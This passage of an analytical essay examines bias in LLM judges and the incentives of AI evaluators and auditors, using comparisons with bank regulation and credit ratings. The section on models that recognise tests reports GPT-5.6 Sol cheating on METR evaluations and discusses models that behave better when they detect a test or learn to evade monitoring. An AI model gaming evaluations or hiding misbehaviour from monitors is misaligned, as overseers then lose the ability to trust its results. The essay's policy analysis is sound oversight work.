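*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models from 2024. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 questions. No judge graded its own answers, but some answers came from a related model in the same family.

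Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' verdicts on each family's answers, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal ratings of the same bank. Checking only whether judges prefer their own family's answers would be misleading. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16 percentage points, but the other judges favoured them too, probably because they were good.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
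|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family did better with a judge from its own family, by an average of 6.7 points. The advantage remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for people's opinions of the answers. It may come partly from familiarity, since judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Changing the mix of judges changed the result of 18.5 percent of comparisons, relative to a panel that weighted all four families equally.

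The order of the answers mattered even more. Judges chose the first answer 78 percent of the time, and in 55 percent of cases they picked a different winner when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order. Someone who could not choose the judge might still gain by choosing which answer came first.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that ten newer judges differed in severity but, on average, did not significantly favour their own work. The degree of self-preference varied widely between judges, so a model that could choose its judge might still benefit.

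Clear instructions may also help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers against a list of specific criteria, and neither showed a clear preference for its own answers. Luna graded both models' answers more leniently, by about one or two points out of 100. The evidence is limited, with only one model from each company, but bank examiners also disagreed most where a rating depended on judgement.

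Automated judges are sometimes stricter than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which they gave essays lower marks than human graders did. It also cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Shared mistakes reduce the gain from shopping among judges, but they also make a panel of judges less useful as a safeguard.

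*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a bias that automated judges share. Their ratings of how wordy a model was had a correlation of 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more automated judges would not correct this bias.

The model under assessment did not choose its judge in any of these experiments, so they measure what a model could gain from a choice but not whether an AI agent would look for a lenient judge if it had the chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is related but different, because the model found ways around the test it had rather than looking for an easier one.

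### Models that recognise a test

A bank that expects examiners can tidy up its accounts before they arrive. An AI model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. This does not prove that the model changed its behaviour as a result. METR also caught the model cheating and by default counted this as failure, so the cheating hardly made the model look better.

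METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI and METR could detect the cheating, they would probably also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Window dressing better describes what Meta did with Llama 4 when it entered a customised version on Chatbot Arena. A bank's managers window-dress deliberately, but a model could learn during training to behave well in tests without anyone intending it. Its developer might then be fooled along with the evaluator.

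Surprise visits, which helped to expose false pollution readings in Gujarat, are also less useful with AI models. A bank cannot prepare for a visit it doesn't expect, because selling bad loans or raising capital takes time, but a model needs no such preparation if it can recognise a test from the task itself. Evaluators can try to make tests look more like ordinary work, or study how a model behaves in actual use. METR argues that tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

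## How far the banking and ratings evidence applies to AI

Letting firms choose their overseers seems to do the most harm under six conditions. No study has tested all six together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Condition | Evidence from outside AI |
|---|---|
| The overseer's income or access depends on the firms it judges | Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began to charge issuers |
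| Leaving is cheap | Emissions-testing garages with more competitors passed more cars |
| The verdict rests on judgement | Federal and state bank examiners disagreed most about management |
| Bad results can stay unpublished | Agencies downgraded mortgage tranches with one rating more often than similar ones with three |
| People who rely on the verdict cannot correct for leniency | Yields on CDOs did not reflect the agencies' adjustments |
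| Errors surface late | Washington Mutual kept a rating of 2 through years of risky lending |

### Dependence and the freedom to leave

AI evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators who need to see a developer's next model may avoid findings that could lead the developer to deny them access. The warning comes partly from evaluators themselves, since Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

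The older studies mostly measured the effect of fees, and none isolated the effect of losing access. The best direct evidence about access comes from the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who admitted that concern about future access influenced their judgement calls. Charities and state institutes are better protected than the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was, because they can survive without a developer's fee. But they cannot study an unreleased model that the developer refuses to share.

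With so few AI developers, evaluators will find it hard to avoid depending on individual clients. Financial auditing rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Washington Mutual supplied up to 15 percent of the OTS's revenue, which was around that limit. An AI evaluator with five equally large clients would get 20 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that evaluators may need other kinds of work.

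An AI developer can drop its evaluator more easily than a bank can drop its regulator, but it will have more trouble finding a replacement. A bank must always have a regulator, whereas a developer can often choose to have no evaluator, much as a company can sell a bond without a rating. But a developer that wants a competent and more lenient evaluator will find few candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on leading models, with perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. For now, an evaluator has more reason to fear that a developer will narrow its task or dismiss it than that a rival will replace it.

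That could change if the field grows as fast as Brundage and colleagues want. They argue that a large pool of auditors would encourage new methods and avoid reliance on a few organisations. The evidence on garages and on Fitch suggests that a larger pool could also make auditors more lenient, at least if they all work for developers.

Developers also have good reasons to choose between evaluators, because competence is scarce. A developer that replaces SecureBio with Apollo may want to know about deception instead of biological threats. Rosen found some sign of similar sorting among banks. AI evaluators probably differ more in expertise, since every bank agency can examine an ordinary bank but few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. A change of evaluator is therefore weaker evidence of shopping than a change of bank charter.

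### Judgement, silence and delay

AI evaluation relies on judgement at least as much as bank examination does. Bank examiners share a rating scale and decades of practice, but Brundage and colleagues find no accepted criteria for AI audits that are detailed enough to use. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much one defensible choice can change the result.

More precise questions would leave auditors less room for leniency. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests, for example, that an auditor ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of American housing law instead of whether it is biased. This helps if someone other than the developer picks the question, because a developer can pick one that gets an accurate answer about something harmless.

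Raji and colleagues describe two cases of this kind among companies that sell software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit by the consultancy ORCAA and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Contracts for testing leading AI models also vary widely, and some developers do not name the evaluator. METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic is better in this respect.

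The studies of mortgage securities give conflicting evidence on how much harm hidden verdicts do. The narrow scope of AI evaluations seems a more immediate concern, because developers have openly negotiated that scope.

Bond investors who suspected hidden ratings could demand a higher yield, but people who rely on an AI evaluation have no comparable way to protect themselves. A customer can see whether a model writes good code but not whether it would deceive its developer, and the model may also harm people who aren't its customers.

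On the other hand, little in AI yet depends legally on a favourable verdict. Credit ratings became more valuable to issuers once governments wrote them into law, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) recounts. From the 1930s American regulators barred banks from buying bonds the agencies considered speculative. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to set how much capital securities firms must hold, and many other rules followed. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that issuers were then buying a "regulatory license" as well as an opinion.

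AI developers have less to gain from a lenient audit than issuers had from a lenient rating, which is a good reason not to expect ratings inflation on the scale of 2006. But Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and want clearer insurance rules to strengthen demand for audits. Both measures would persuade more developers to accept audits, but would also make a lenient audit more valuable to them. It would be safer to decide who picks and pays the auditors before contracts depend on the result.

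Millions of users may find an ordinary fault within days of a model's release, but a model's willingness to deceive its developer, or its usefulness to a terrorist, may stay hidden for years. Developers also change their models so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. If something goes wrong six months later, the evaluator can plausibly say that it tested a different system, which helps protect its reputation.

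### Private regulators that compete for developers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose letting AI developers choose their regulator. A government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and could switch.

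Hadfield and Clark believe that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority. They hope a market for oversight will attract money and engineers to the work. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

Some proponents of licensed private regulators for AI accept that these regulators might cheat to win business. They argue that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because any that missed the government's target would risk losing its licence. They also argue that rival regulators would have a reason to expose cheating, and that a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

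This answer is convincing for self-driving cars, because a government can compare regulators by counting accidents. It is less convincing for the dangers that worry people most about leading AI models. In Hadfield and Clark's example, which concerns biological weapons, developers would have to hire a licensed company to attack their models and look for weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that the models would not help terrorists make such weapons, and would also decide what counts as high confidence. Nobody can wait for attacks to find out which company was too lenient, so the experts would have to judge the companies' methods, much as inspectors general judged bank examiners.

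The small number of AI developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. If there were only a few regulators, the threat to revoke a regulator's licence would also be weak, because if a government closed one of two, the other would have to take on all its clients at once.

The history of credit ratings supports this concern. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an earlier version of the proposal, points out that so many rules relied on the main agencies' ratings that nobody believed the SEC would withdraw its approval of those agencies. The SEC had little power over their work anyway, since a 2006 law forbade it to regulate their methods. The paper also cites 2019 research by Baghai and Becker, which found that after errors forced Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it won back business by giving more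 optimistic ratings than its competitors. This is some evidence against the theory that reputation keeps assessors honest, because a damaged reputation led to more leniency in this case.

Hadfield and Clark draw a further warning from the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The American aviation regulator had let manufacturers' own staff do much of its safety work. Government auditors reported in 2015 that one inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these staff had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Licensed regulators would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but a government that neglected to check them would have the same problem.

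### How a government would have to pay them

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a formal model of such a market. Each regulator chooses to be careful or careless. In the main example, careful regulators catch 60 percent of unsafe companies and make a loss of 1 before any government payment, while careless regulators catch none and break even. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safely to work.

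The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty is a payment for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. If either payment is worth 1.2, the regulator's profit is as follows.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
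|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safely | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Safely only if the regulator is careful | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row matters most, because there a careful regulator actually changes what companies do. Bounties fail in this case. A careful regulator frightens companies into behaving well, so it finds nobody to catch and earns nothing for its trouble. Regulators learn to be careless, and companies go back to cutting corners. With vigilant payments, a careful regulator makes a profit of 0.20 and a careless one loses its payment. In general, the payment must be larger than

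(careless regulator's profit − careful regulator's profit) ÷ (1 − p²),

where both profits exclude the payment and p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. With p at zero, the payment has to be above 1.

Vigilant payments don't fully solve the problem. If every company is safe, a careless regulator makes 1.20 and a careful one only 0.20, so regulators become less careful until companies start taking risks again. Larger payments keep more regulators careful, but they also slow down companies whose risks are worth taking. Bova and colleagues find that a single government regulator with the same detection rate would reduce risk further but would also lead to much more unnecessary regulation.

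The model leaves out regulator shopping because it assigns companies to regulators, although Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more to a regulator they thought would be favourable. In the example above, a careful regulator is better off by only 0.20, so just over 0.20 in extra fees from developers to a careless regulator would reverse the result. The model therefore supports vigilant payments when somebody else assigns the regulator, but is much less informative when developers choose their own.

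Bova and colleagues suggest that a market with many regulators would be hard to corrupt, because a company would struggle to collude with most of them. But a company that can choose its regulator needs to find only one that is lenient. They admit that their model does not include regulatory capture, and that the prize for being first with a new AI system might outweigh anything a government could pay.

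### Outsiders and professional auditors

Raji and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from Hadfield and Clark. They recommend that a regulator or an accrediting body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for audits. They also want an oversight board to set rules and discipline auditors. Their main evidence on how auditors are paid is the Gujarat trial.

They also compared 13 kinds of audit in the United States, ten of which they class as third-party audits. In six of those ten, including audits of children's products and organic food, the firm picks and pays a private auditor. In the other four, such as nursing home inspections, a public agency does the audit. None of the ten has a public body assigning private auditors, so American practice tells us little about how the recommendation would work. All six schemes with private auditors require accreditation, which suggests that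 lawmakers have usually tried to make auditors competent and left firms free to choose among them.

Raji and colleagues also want to protect outsiders whom no company has hired, such as journalists and university researchers. A developer cannot shop among them, but it can make their work difficult, as Facebook did when it ordered researchers at New York University to stop studying its advertisements. Outsiders are well placed to find discrimination or other harm in a product that people already use, but they are less able to find dangers in a model that only its developer can run.

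Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors with deep access to confidential information. Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach that level.

They propose standard contract terms so that a developer cannot shop around for an auditor that offers a friendlier deal. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and auditors' pay not to depend on their findings. They recognise that this is not enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee may still hope for the next contract, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. They list insurers, regulators, business customers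 and an industry levy as possible sources of money, but recommend none because there is so little evidence.

### What the remedies could achieve

The Gujarat trial is the best single piece of evidence for assigning evaluators from a pool, although it tested this only as part of a package. The auditors there were also more interchangeable than AI evaluators are, so a lottery for AI could send experts on hacking to study biological risks. A better version would draw only from organisations qualified for the particular question and assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated audits. But long assignments may make evaluators more lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

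Having someone other than the developer pay evaluators would help, but it would solve less in AI than in Gujarat, because evaluators would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw if displeased. Insurers are promising payers if they must cover the damage, because they lose money when an auditor is too lenient. They would care less about disasters that their policies exclude.

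Overseers should also stop doing other business with the companies they oversee. Raji and colleagues cite research in which garages that could sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic creates a similar temptation to be lenient.

Re-checks may be the most useful remedy in the short term because they can work even while developers still choose their evaluators. They seem to have worked in Gujarat on auditors hired by the plants. AI models are easier to re-check than factories or banks, whose condition changes from week to week. A developer can preserve the exact model that an evaluator tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it months later. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the second team would need enough runs to tell a false report from chance. Re-checks would catch invented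 or selective scores more easily than poor judgement about what the scores mean.

Publishing every commissioned result would make it harder to hide a bad verdict. The models of credit ratings support this, and Sangiorgi and Spatt's model suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which ratings exist. A public register could therefore list each evaluation when it begins, with the evaluator's name and the general question, and later record whether the evaluator finished it. Details that would help an attacker could stay secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators also write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This would prevent a developer and its evaluator from quietly changing the test after poor early results, but a developer could still predict which evaluator will be lenient and approach only that one, as issuers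 of securities could.

A limit on switching during a dispute would copy the rule that now restrains troubled banks. No study has measured what that rule achieves, so the case for it rests on banks such as Colonial. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be fairly easy, because their regulators would otherwise have little reason to improve. Both aims can be met if a developer can leave at any time except while a serious finding is unresolved. Unlike a bank, a developer can drop its evaluator without replacing it, so the limit would have to cover that too. The old evaluator should also have to pass its findings to the new one, to avoid a handover like Vineyard's.

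Brundage and colleagues also want one body to oversee all the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American company auditors since the Enron scandal. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors that this board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. This suggests that inspection improves audits, though the two groups may differ in other ways. With only one overseer in a country, auditors there could not shop for a lenient one. But the system would depend on that body's budget and willingness to act, and it might hesitate to disqualify an auditor when only a handful of others could do the work.

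These remedies do little about a developer that refuses evaluation altogether. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company withholds access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst and say so in their report, as financial auditors can. This approach works only once an audit has begun, so it depends on laws such as Illinois's that make audits compulsory.
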